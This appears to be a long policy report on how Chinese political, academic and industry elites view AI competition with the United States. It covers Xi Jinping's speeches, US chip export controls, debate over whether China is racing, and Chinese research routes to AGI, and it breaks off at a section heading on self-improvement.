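# How Chinese elites see the AI competition with the United States and how they think China can close the gap

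## Who are the Chinese elites, and how can outsiders know what they think?

Artificial intelligence has become one of the main areas of competition between China and the United States. American companies design the best chips for building and running AI models, and since 2019 the US government has restricted what Chinese companies can buy. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, describe China as the United States' main competitor in AI, with a large scientific workforce, abundant data and a vast home market.

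How China deals with its disadvantages depends on its AI elites, the fairly small number of people who influence policy, companies, research or expert debate. How much their statements reveal about their views depends on who is speaking and to whom. For example, a founder courting investors and an engineer chatting with a foreign visitor may describe the same chip differently, and a Party leader may not mention it at all.

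### The people whose views matter

Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, is at the top of the Chinese elite and presides over the Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior officials. He seldom speaks about AI at length. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, closely studied a short official summary of Xi's remarks from April 2025 because so few direct statements exist. In July 2026 Xi opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, giving his first keynote in the event's nine-year history, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

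The State Council, China's cabinet, and its ministries turn the leader's priorities into plans, money and rules. The National Development and Reform Commission steers investment, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees manufacturers and telecoms, and the Cyberspace Administration polices online content, including what AI models produce. The Ministry of Commerce runs China's own export controls. Local governments hand out office space, some computing power and introductions. A mayor who praises the local AI cluster is also making a case for promotion, because regional leaders are judged, Graylin and colleagues report, on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability.

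Some academics are close to the government. Gao Wen, a Peking University professor, directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which has military ties. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who trained many of China's best researchers, has received a personal letter of praise from Xi. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, has lectured to the Politburo three times, though not on AI. State-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory build their own models and test those built by others.

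Another group is the companies, which include large ones such as Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei, and younger model developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. In Afra Wang's interview *Topology of "China AI"* (2025), "H", an engineer at one of the large firms, describes seven circles in Chinese AI: academic societies and national laboratories, big technology firms, government-led industry bodies, research institutes, open-source foundations, start-ups with their investors, and DeepSeek on its own. People who belong to several circles connect them. H thinks coordination between circles is weak, so officials end up brokering compromises and choosing a direction. H also says that most founders follow market opportunities, while a newer group, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, has a technical mission.

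International relations scholars work in universities and think tanks, some of which belong to ministries, and write more about American intentions than about model training. Military writers form a separate community around institutions such as the Academy of Military Science and the National Defence University. They write about "intelligentized warfare", the Chinese military's term for war in which AI shapes weapons, command and decisions.

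These groups overlap. Graylin and colleagues report that the state now owns part of even DeepSeek, the most independent-looking company.

### How expert advice reaches the leaders

The best-documented channel is the Politburo study session, a meeting of about two hours at which an outside expert usually lectures. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, began the practice after taking over the Party in 2002. According to the ChinaTalk contributor, Party staff choose the lecturer and work on the text with them until it fits the leader's priorities. A scholar who lectured in 2013 said that preparing took more than three months, and there can be three dress rehearsals. The lecture therefore publicizes a position that the leader mostly holds already, and is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

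A Politburo study session can still signal action. Ministry guidelines issued in 2021 quoted a 2019 session on blockchain, and a July 2023 session on military governance came shortly before a purge of generals.

The Politburo has held two sessions on AI. Gao Wen lectured at the first in 2018, a year after China published its first national AI plan. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured at the second on 25 April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's models drew worldwide attention. Zheng works on computer vision and robotics, which suits a leadership that wants AI in factories. Xinhua's official summary, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), reports that Xi called for self-reliance, national mobilisation of resources and a priority on practical application. The Politburo held a related session on "future industries" on 30 January 2026, and an English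 translation appears in *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The legislature also holds lectures, and these can be more informative than the Politburo's. In April 2024 the computer scientist Sun Ninghui spoke about AI and computing to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which put the full text online. The Politburo releases only a summary of Xi's remarks, without the expert's lecture. Advisory committees leave the least public record. Zheng, for instance, sat on the first expert committee advising the state on information technology, but his membership alone does not show what advice he gave.

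Chinese leaders sometimes appear to adopt phrases from experts. Xue Lan was lead author of a report that described AI safety as a "global public good", meaning that everyone benefits when someone reduces the dangers. In April 2025 Xi said that AI itself could be an "international public good". The ChinaTalk contributor finds it plausible that Xi's wording came from Xue's. But Xi was talking about spreading the technology, especially to developing countries, so he may have adopted the phrase without Xue's argument about safety.

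### Which statements carry authority

China has no official ranking of sources, but outsiders can rank them by who must approve a text and who must obey it. Party decisions, State Council documents and Xi's speeches come first, since officials have to act on them. Next is *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, which prints leaders' speeches and explains the current line. *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, ranks just below, and its unsigned commentaries are more authoritative than columns by outside contributors. *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid, belongs to the same newspaper group, but even a fierce editorial there does not commit the government to anything.

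Scholars' essays rank lower still. They have to get past editors and censors, but they commit only the scholars themselves, and only loosely. Conference remarks and personal posts on platforms such as WeChat rank lowest.

An authoritative source is not necessarily well informed. A *Qiushi* article is good evidence of what officials are supposed to say about Chinese chips, but an engineer who has spent three months moving a model onto those chips knows better whether they work.

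Thirty public statements that repeat Xi's position are closer to one piece of evidence about what elites think than to thirty. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* records, for example, that after the April 2025 session, provincial leaders quickly made public declarations in line with Xi's instructions.

### Why public and private judgments differ

Practitioners who talked to Graylin and colleagues described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and one rated them "less than H100", a chip Nvidia launched in 2022. Huawei gave a more favourable impression in public at WAIC in July 2026, where it unveiled the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system that links up to 8,192 of its Ascend chips so that they work as one computer. Visitors to the stand saw a national champion with an answer to American sanctions.

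Both accounts can be true, since a large cluster makes up for some of the weakness of each chip. But companies speaking publicly and people speaking privately also have different incentives. Huawei has customers to win and a patriotic role to play, and other Chinese AI and chip firms want to impress investors because they are selling shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong or preparing to. The private remarks also call for caution, because people who want relief from sanctions have reason to overstate their shortages. The listeners were policy analysts with an American audience, and Chinese participants also used the week to ask for removal from US blacklists and to argue that chip shortages lead laboratories to cut corners on safety.

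Patriotism leads people to exaggerate the other side's troubles. H told Wang that Chinese media often gloat too early when OpenAI or Meta stumbles, while serious people in the industry do not believe that OpenAI has lost its edge. Censorship, or the fear of it, tends to make people leave things out. When *AI 2027*, an American scenario about a race to superhuman AI, came out in April 2025, the mainstream sites Sina Finance and The Paper ran an article whose timeline omitted everything about China. It is unclear whether the writer, an editor or an official made the cuts, and outsiders can infer very little about anyone's beliefs from omissions of this kind.

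No representative survey of Chinese decision-makers exists to correct for any of this. Foreign readers depend on the texts that the Party releases and translators select. The most extensive public account of the April 2025 session is a single Xinhua report, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project. Translations also vary. Xinhua translates Xi's phrase for state-led pooling of companies, laboratories and money behind a strategic technology as a "new system for mobilizing the resources nationwide", while CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, uses "new structure for leveraging national capabilities" and many analysts write "new whole-nation system". Xinhua also changed Xi's "international" public good to a "global" one, which the ChinaTalk contributor considers a mistranslation that alters the meaning.

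Interviews are also biased, because the people who talk to foreign researchers are often like H, who studied in California, reads American AI forums and works largely in English. Provincial planning officials are much harder to reach.

### The AI stack and other basic terms

Policymakers in China and the United States treat AI as a stack of interdependent layers: energy, chips, data centres, software, models and applications. A country can be strong in one layer and weak in another, so a claim that China is "ahead" or "behind" means little unless the speaker names the layer.

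The chips that matter most are accelerators, which perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) lead the market, and Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known Chinese alternative. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly. Factories print the circuits by lithography, which uses light to draw patterns on silicon. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light. Data centres hold thousands of accelerators and the network that connects them. The software layer includes CUDA, the Nvidia tools that most developers use to program its chips. Moving a model to Huawei's chips means redoing some of that programming.

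"Compute" is the processing power that all this provides. Developers use it for training, which creates a model, and for inference, which runs the model for users. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability so far. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model.

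Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most intellectual tasks. In recursive self-improvement, AI would do the research that produces more capable AI, which would then do further research. Self-reliance and diffusion come up constantly in Chinese policy. Self-reliance is the aim of producing critical technology without foreign suppliers. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use, which is the purpose of AI Plus, the national programme that the State Council set out in August 2025.

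### US chip restrictions since 2019

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. Its Entity List names foreign organisations to which American suppliers may not sell certain goods without a licence. According to CSIS, the early listings of Huawei and its chipmaker SMIC were meant to keep both companies from making chips more advanced than the 10-nanometre generation. Later rules covered all of China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) sets out most of the main steps up to September 2025.

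| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Put Huawei on the Entity List |
| May 2020 | Extended US control to foreign factories that use American technology to make Huawei's chips |
| December 2020 | Put SMIC on the Entity List |
| October 2022 | Restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of equipment for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Restricted the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2022 limits |
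| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and listed 140 more organisations |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights |
| Spring 2025 | Abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, and required a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China |
| July–August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds |

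Since then Washington has loosened some rules and tightened others. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). BIS eased its licensing policy on 14 January 2026, according to Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures.

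Washington then approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricted the imports. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, returned to run Nvidia within days, and Reuters' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026) reported that his return had intensified the dispute.

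The newest restriction covers chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent American accelerators. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that BIS wants to stop these companies from using such rentals to get round the export rules. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter anywhere in the world has needed a licence since 19 November 2026 if it knows that controlled chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.

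The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide significant compute to such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned buyers. It formally deletes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

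In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended its restrictions to affiliates of companies on its lists, then suspended the change that November for a year. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

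## What do China's leaders want from AI, and do they call it a race?

China's leaders set ambitious goals for AI well before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. They want AI to make the economy more productive, reduce China's dependence on foreign suppliers, strengthen national security and the Party's control, and raise China's standing abroad. They have talked about international competition in AI since 2017. But Xi's main speeches on the subject do not describe a race with the United States, let alone a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

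### The 2017 plan and its 2030 target

In July 2017 the State Council issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which set the goal of making China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The plan has three steps, each with targets for the size of the AI industry.

| Year | Where China should stand | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
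| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

China's core AI industry has already passed its 2030 target, by the country's own count. *习近平总书记指引人工智能发展与治理* (Zhang, Sun and Gong, 2026), a Xinhua article on Xi's guidance of AI, puts the industry's size at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. That is weak evidence of technological leadership, because an industry can earn a lot from products that rely on foreign chips or ideas. The broader goal of being the world's main centre of innovation has no agreed measure.

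In 2017, the State Council claimed that China led the world in recognising speech and images and ranked second in scientific papers and patents. But it also wrote that China had far too few top researchers and lacked major original results in areas including basic theory, core algorithms, and high-end chips and software. So China's leaders already saw chips as a weakness five years before Washington restricted sales of advanced AI chips to the whole country.

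In the plan's opening assessment, the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wrote that "the world's major developed countries" were using it to strengthen their economies and protect their security. The assessment does not name the United States, the obvious leader of that group. The State Council also had reasons for the plan besides competition, including the need for new sources of growth, an ageing population and pressure on the environment.

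### Xi's two Politburo speeches on AI

Xi took up the same themes when he spoke to the Politburo on 31 October 2018. According to the official summary, translated in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), he said AI would help China "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition". He wanted China to be among the leaders in AI theory and to have the most important technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". He also compared AI to the lead goose in a flock, because progress in AI pulls other fields along.

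Most of the 2018 summary is about using AI within China. Xi asked for AI in factories, schools, hospitals, transport, care for the elderly and government offices. The summary doesn't mention any other country, although Xi said AI was influencing the structure of international politics and economics.

By the second session, on 25 April 2025, Washington had restricted AI chips, chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. Xi told the Politburo that China's overall strength in AI had made a leap, but that "we must face disparities head-on" and redouble efforts, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He asked for concentrated work on high-end chips and foundational software, the basic programs on which other software runs. He listed China's strengths as plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many places to apply AI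 and a huge market.

In the published summary, Xi did not say which country China was behind. Reuters' *Xi calls for AI self-reliance amid tariff war with United States* (2025) added the comparison, reporting that he had stressed the urgency of closing the technology gap with the United States. This is a reasonable reading of what he meant, since no other country was clearly ahead of China.

Translation also affects how competitive Xi sounds. In CSET's translation, he wanted China to "win superiority in the field of AI". Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, translated the same phrase as "gain the advantage". *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, had a subheading about gaining "first-mover advantage" and a "competitive edge". All three versions are about getting ahead of others, but "superiority" suggests dominance, while a "competitive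 edge" is something any company might want.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan and Xi's speeches in 2026

The 15th Five-Year Plan, approved in March 2026, runs to 2030, the same end date as the 2017 plan. Zhang and colleagues describe how AI has become more prominent in the five-year plans. The 13th mentioned it, the 14th made it one of seven frontier fields for research, and the 15th calls for fully implementing AI Plus. The newest plan thus gives more weight to using AI throughout the economy, while Xi continues to press for research breakthroughs.

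Xi describes the five-year plan differently to different audiences. *Decoding the Book of Xi Jinping* (Global Times, 2026) reports that on 8 July 2026 he told a national meeting of scientists and engineers in Beijing that the plan's five years were a "critical phase for tackling tough challenges" in building China's scientific and technological strength. He also demanded faster progress towards self-reliance, according to *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (Beijing Review, 2026). Four months later, he told business leaders from around the Pacific that the same plan was "an invitation for cooperation" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, Xi, 2026).

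These descriptions are compatible, because China can welcome foreign investors and customers while replacing the foreign chips that Washington might cut off. But someone who heard only the November speech would underestimate how much of the plan aims to reduce dependence on other countries.

Xi's most detailed recent statement on AI was his speech at WAIC in Shanghai on 17 July, nine days after he addressed the scientists. The audience included foreign officials, and Xi presented AI as a shared project whose development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a common Chinese complaint about US export controls.

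The Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), is a little sharper. Its phrase for "a single country" is closer to "a certain country", which sounds more like a hint at a particular one. But the speech never uses the word "competition", and it mentions the United States only once, as the place where young scholars first proposed the idea of artificial intelligence 70 years ago.

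Xi was similarly restrained when China hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. At the leaders' meeting on 19 November, he called AI an engine of growth and asked for a "nondiscriminatory environment for cooperation" in technology (Xi, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). President Trump was there (*High stakes in the tech capital*, 2026), and Xi, as chairman, had little reason to talk about overtaking the United States.

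State media gave Chinese readers a more assertive message that autumn. In September *Qiushi* printed a speech on basic research that Xi had given in April, and the main evening television news led with it, according to *Xi Jinping on Strengthening Basic Research* (Cowhig, 2026). Two weeks later a Xinhua commentary in People's Daily, *China's sci-tech self-reliance matters at home and beyond* (2026), called self-reliance "a national imperative". It opened with the science ministry's statement that China was quickly turning from a participant in world science into "a pioneer and leader".

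### Four aims

**Growth and productivity.** In 2018 Xi said that the Chinese economy had moved from rapid growth to a stage in which quality mattered more, and that it urgently needed innovations such as AI. He wanted AI to raise the productivity of "all factors", which means getting more output from the same workers, machines and money. The September 2026 commentary argued that China's decades-old model of growth through cheap manufacturing, heavy industry and property "has run its course".

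This helps explain why Xi talks so much about robots and factories. At the APEC business summit, he described China as a huge testing ground where companies try out and improve new technologies, such as farm robots and drone delivery, in real use. If AI is mainly a way to raise output, a model slightly worse than the best American one can still be very valuable.

China's leaders want **independence from foreign suppliers**. At a Beijing technology park in February 2026, Xi called scientific and technological self-reliance the "key" to China's modernisation, according to People's Daily's *Xi's commitment to the people* (2026). Independence protects their other aims, because an economy and an army that run on AI are vulnerable if a rival can cut off their chips.

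But independence also slows the growth that AI should bring, because Chinese companies that have to use weaker domestic chips get less computing power for their money. Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 after Washington had approved buyers, which suggests that the leaders will accept some of this slowdown.

**Security and Party control.** The State Council wrote in 2017 that AI should strengthen national defence. It also expected AI to help officials follow the public's mood, or "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", so that they could react early and maintain social stability. In 2018, Xi called for wide use of AI in public security.

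The leaders also want control over AI itself. In Chinese policy, AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable" does not cause accidents, help criminals or escape human control. The similar phrase "autonomously controllable" describes technology that foreigners cannot cut off. In 2025 Xi asked for both, along with systems to monitor AI, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. At WAIC he said that AI must always remain under human control, and he ended by calling for timely measures to prevent people from losing control of it.

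**International standing.** The 2030 target is partly about prestige, but China's leaders also want influence over the rules for AI. In 2025 Xi called for global AI standards and norms "at an early date". A year later in Shanghai he celebrated the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and which is based there. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. He offered AI cooperation centres for groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

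China can win influence this way without having the world's best model. A government that wants storm warnings or trained engineers may care more about price and access than about a few months' difference in capability.

### Is the race story American?

Many Americans who talk about an AI race have in mind what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the "dominance doctrine". In this view, once AI can improve itself, the country with the best AI would also improve its AI fastest, so even a small lead would keep growing. That country could use its superintelligent AI to invent new weapons, disarm its rivals with little loss to itself and stay dominant indefinitely, so coming second might be worth almost nothing.

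Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that the story of China and the United States racing towards this prize "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He does not deny that China competes with the United States in AI, and Amadori and colleagues quote him as finding it plausible that a leader in AI could one day make its advantage permanent.

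American officials and advisers have promoted the story of an AI race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His interior secretary, Doug Burgum, has said that the United States cannot lose the "AI arms race" to China, in a clip played on the podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) from Brookings, a Washington think tank. Most of the people Amadori and colleagues quote in favour of the dominance doctrine also work in the United States.

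Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies, which may gain from exaggerating the threat. They see little sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They point out that neither country has adopted the secrecy and tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that the US government has loosened its chip restrictions.

The public record can show what China's leaders ask officials and companies to do, but it cannot rule out a secret race to superintelligence. A government pursuing one would have good reasons not to talk about it. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge this limit by adding "at any rate in public".

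Experts on US-China relations disagree about how well the word "race" fits. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in the podcast that it "flattens everything", because Chinese leaders mostly want to use AI throughout the economy. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama administration, agreed that the word was too simple, but he called the idea of a race "more baked into the dynamic in China". He thought China has a real political and economic drive to race, while the United States mostly uses the word to justify policies after the fact.

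Some Chinese writing supports Edelman. In August 2026 *People's Daily* printed *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳* by Chen and Li (2026), two researchers at a centre in Fujian province that studies Xi's thought. They wrote that AI was increasingly a "winner takes all" field in which a country that is one step slow may lose the initiative. They urged China to seize the "commanding heights" at the frontier of AI, and noted that the best developers now release new models within weeks instead of months.

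This sounds like a race, though a different one from the dominance doctrine's. Chen and Li argue for speed because AI ecosystems lock people in. Once developers and customers have built their products around one set of chips, software and models, switching is expensive, so the early leader keeps its market. Computer operating systems have worked this way for decades. Chen and Li also wrote that speed without stability is reckless, and they gave about as much space to safety as to speed. As outside contributors, they have less authority than Xi or the State Council.

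### Competition without a finish line

The official texts best support the view that China's leaders are competing for national strength. Such a competition covers many technologies and has no finish line, and a country benefits from doing well even if it comes second. This view fits both of Xi's Politburo speeches and the 2017 plan, which sets targets for industry, public services and defence. It also fits Xi's emphasis on chips, which matter for growth and security whether or not anyone builds superintelligence.

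The texts contain little evidence that China's leaders see AI as a race to one decisive invention. Xi wants breakthroughs in basic theory, but he also asks for AI in care homes, government offices and traditional industries. A leader who expected a single breakthrough to settle the contest would probably concentrate chips, researchers and money on building the strongest possible model.

Diplomacy explains part of the remaining difference between Chinese and American language. Xi spoke to the Politburo about winning an advantage, but to foreigners in Shanghai about a symphony of nations. He has good reasons to avoid the word "race" with foreign audiences. China wants access to foreign technology and support from developing countries, and open talk of overtaking the United States would strengthen the case for more export controls.

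But diplomacy cannot be the whole explanation. If Xi were only hiding a race to superintelligence from foreigners, we would expect officials to hint at it when they talk to each other. The closest public evidence of those discussions is the Politburo summaries, which describe competition over technology and industry. The summaries are an imperfect test, though, because the Party publishes them knowing foreigners will read them.

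Chinese leaders could also change their minds. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to race if the American story of an AI race becomes widely accepted.

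## Do Chinese elites expect AGI to decide the competition?

Outside observers disagree about how much artificial general intelligence (AGI) matters to China's leaders. Chan (2026), a Brookings scholar, told a congressional committee on 16 April 2026 that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI". He said they want AI to make industry and services more productive, and that most Chinese AI companies focus on efficient models, wide adoption and robots. He named DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions because both talk about building AGI.

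*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) takes the opposite view. Johnson, of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that the Party pursues AGI and everyday applications together. Johnson says applications bring growth and legitimacy now, while frontier research could give China a general intelligence that no foreign supplier controls.

### What does 通用人工智能 mean?

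Much of this disagreement depends on how to translate one Chinese term, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two mean "general" or "for general use", so the term can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", which handles many kinds of task. A chatbot that translates, summarises and writes code is general-purpose AI, even if it falls well short of AGI.

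Chinese writers could remove the ambiguity by moving "general" next to "intelligence" (人工通用智能), but they rarely do. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that the usual term refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, whether below, at or above human level.

After the official summary of a 2023 Politburo meeting used the term, the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, published an explanation that left unclear whether it meant general-purpose AI or AGI. The explanation contrasted "general" AI with "specialised" AI, which can do only specific tasks. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, takes this as a sign that officials meant general-purpose AI. But the passage he quotes also gives "strong AI" as another name for general AI and describes a system that draws inferences as a person does, which is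 close to AGI.

The ambiguity matters most in the State Council's 2017 national plan, which uses the term once, in a call for research on "data-driven" mathematical models and theories. If the term meant AGI, China's government was already funding the pursuit of human-level AI five years before ChatGPT. If it meant general-purpose AI, officials only wanted methods that would work on more than one problem. That was still ambitious in 2017, when the program that had beaten the best Go players could only play Go.

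A single phrase in a long plan is not enough to tell which they meant. Johnson treats it as the start of China's AGI policy, but also writes that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI.

Hannas and colleagues (2022) see another hint in the plan's aim of a "first-mover advantage". They argue that moving first in AI implies an ever-wider lead, because AI may learn to produce better versions of itself. But the State Council could have wanted China to be first for ordinary commercial reasons, such as winning customers before they commit to a rival's products.

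### The Five-Year Plan and the case for AGI

The wording of the 15th Five-Year Plan is harder to dismiss. Its drafters wrote that China should "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in Qian's translation (*How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, 2026). In the next sentence they called for progress on "general-purpose large models", using a different term, 通用大模型. Qian concludes that the drafters see AGI as separate from general-purpose models.

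Johanna Costigan, who co-edited DigiChina's collection of expert comments on the plan, still prefers "general-purpose AI" as the translation. Qian's reading is more convincing, because the drafters used a different phrase for versatile models in the next sentence.

Even so, AGI is a small part of the plan. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another contributor to DigiChina's collection, counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan and noted that the drafters often wrote "accelerate". They chose the milder "explore" for AGI. Costigan adds that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, does not mention AGI.

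Johnson's best evidence comes from local governments. Beijing's city government backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020, and in 2023 called for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Shanghai announced its own programme in April 2025. Chan replies that local officials use "AGI" almost interchangeably with "AI" and pay for the same computing power, data and applications under either name.

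Some Chinese AI programmes are pursuing AGI. BIGAI, for example, is trying to build agents with core human mental abilities. Other programmes look more like ordinary industrial policy, such as a 2023 contest for "general AI" applications that Anhui province co-hosted, with subsidies for winning projects that settled there.

Johnson is least persuasive on AI Plus. He argues that the State Council made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, but he infers this from its enthusiasm for AI agents and large models. According to Chan, the AI Plus document does not directly mention AGI.

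Chan also looks at Beijing's actions. A government racing to build AGI would probably import as many Nvidia chips as it could, take over private data centres to pool their computing power, and keep its best models secret. When Chan wrote in February 2026, Beijing was doing none of these things. Its approach to secrecy may be changing, since Graylin and colleagues cite press reports from July that officials were considering limits on foreign access to the most capable Chinese models.

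These signs are evidence against a sprint to AGI, but weaker evidence against a slower pursuit, because a government that expected AGI in 15 years might well protect its own chipmakers first. The evidence best fits a state that funds some AGI research but does not organise its AI policy around AGI.

### Three Chinese routes to AGI

Chinese researchers who want to build AGI disagree about how to do it. One route is to keep improving large language models. At AGI-Next, a meeting in Beijing on 10 January 2026, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, compared this process to a child's education (translated transcript in ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). The model first memorises by learning to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. It then learns to reason through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems, software checks the answers,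 and training strengthens the approaches that worked.

Tang gave an example of the second step. Users found that Zhipu's GLM-4.5 could not produce a working version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single request. Zhipu responded by collecting many programming environments in which the model could practise and get feedback.

Tang expects further scaling to help, but to become more expensive. He said developers had gone from about 10 terabytes of training data to 30 and might reach 100, but a company could spend one or two billion on the next step and gain very little. He thinks the missing pieces include better memory, the ability to keep learning after training ends, and a way to combine sight, sound and touch.

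Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, and now runs BIGAI, rejects the reliance on huge amounts of data. His slogan there is "small data, big tasks". A language model is trained on a large part of the internet to predict text. Zhu wants an agent that learns from much less data, as a child does, and can handle many tasks because it has goals of its own.

BIGAI's best-known demonstration is TongTong, a little girl simulated in a virtual world. According to Zhu's abstract for a talk at ICLR (2025), a leading machine-learning conference, TongTong has a system of values that gives rise to desires and goals. She forms plans from these, acts on them and keeps learning. Her design connects a cognitive architecture, a set of functions for skills and another set for values.

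Zhu is also chief scientist of a Peking University institute in Wuhan that is building a "large-scale social simulator", which a BIGAI researcher described as a virtual society of millions of people. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) argues that the simulator's builders expect AI to become more general by learning from the life of a whole city, and want to give the AI values set by the Party.

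But in October 2024 Zhu described using the simulator to give officials early warnings, run social policy experiments and monitor people's movements. The simulator is better evidence that officials want a tool for governing cities than that they expect AGI to emerge in Wuhan.

The third route is to learn through robots, an approach called embodied AI. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, described it as a loop, in an interview that Qian quotes:

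1. Developers build a "brain" that understands language and images.
2. They add a world model, which predicts what will happen if the system acts, for example that a cup pushed off a table will fall.
3. They give the system hands and feet, so that it can test its predictions.
4. The results go back into training, the model improves and the loop starts again.

Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor who pioneered embodied AI in China in the 1980s, expects AI to develop in three stages: language models interact with people, then agents interact with virtual worlds, and finally robots interact with the physical world. He thinks real intelligence needs a body, because an agent has to perceive the world, act on it and learn from what happens. Local governments are helping to collect data for training robots by paying for "boot camps" where hundreds of robots, some remotely controlled by people, practise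 everyday tasks.

Many researchers combine these routes. Andrew Yao considers embodied AI crucial but expects large models to remain the foundation. DeepSeek has bet on mathematics and coding, natural language, and models that handle images as well as text, but Qian sees no clear interest in robots at the company.

### Self-improvement in software and in the physical world

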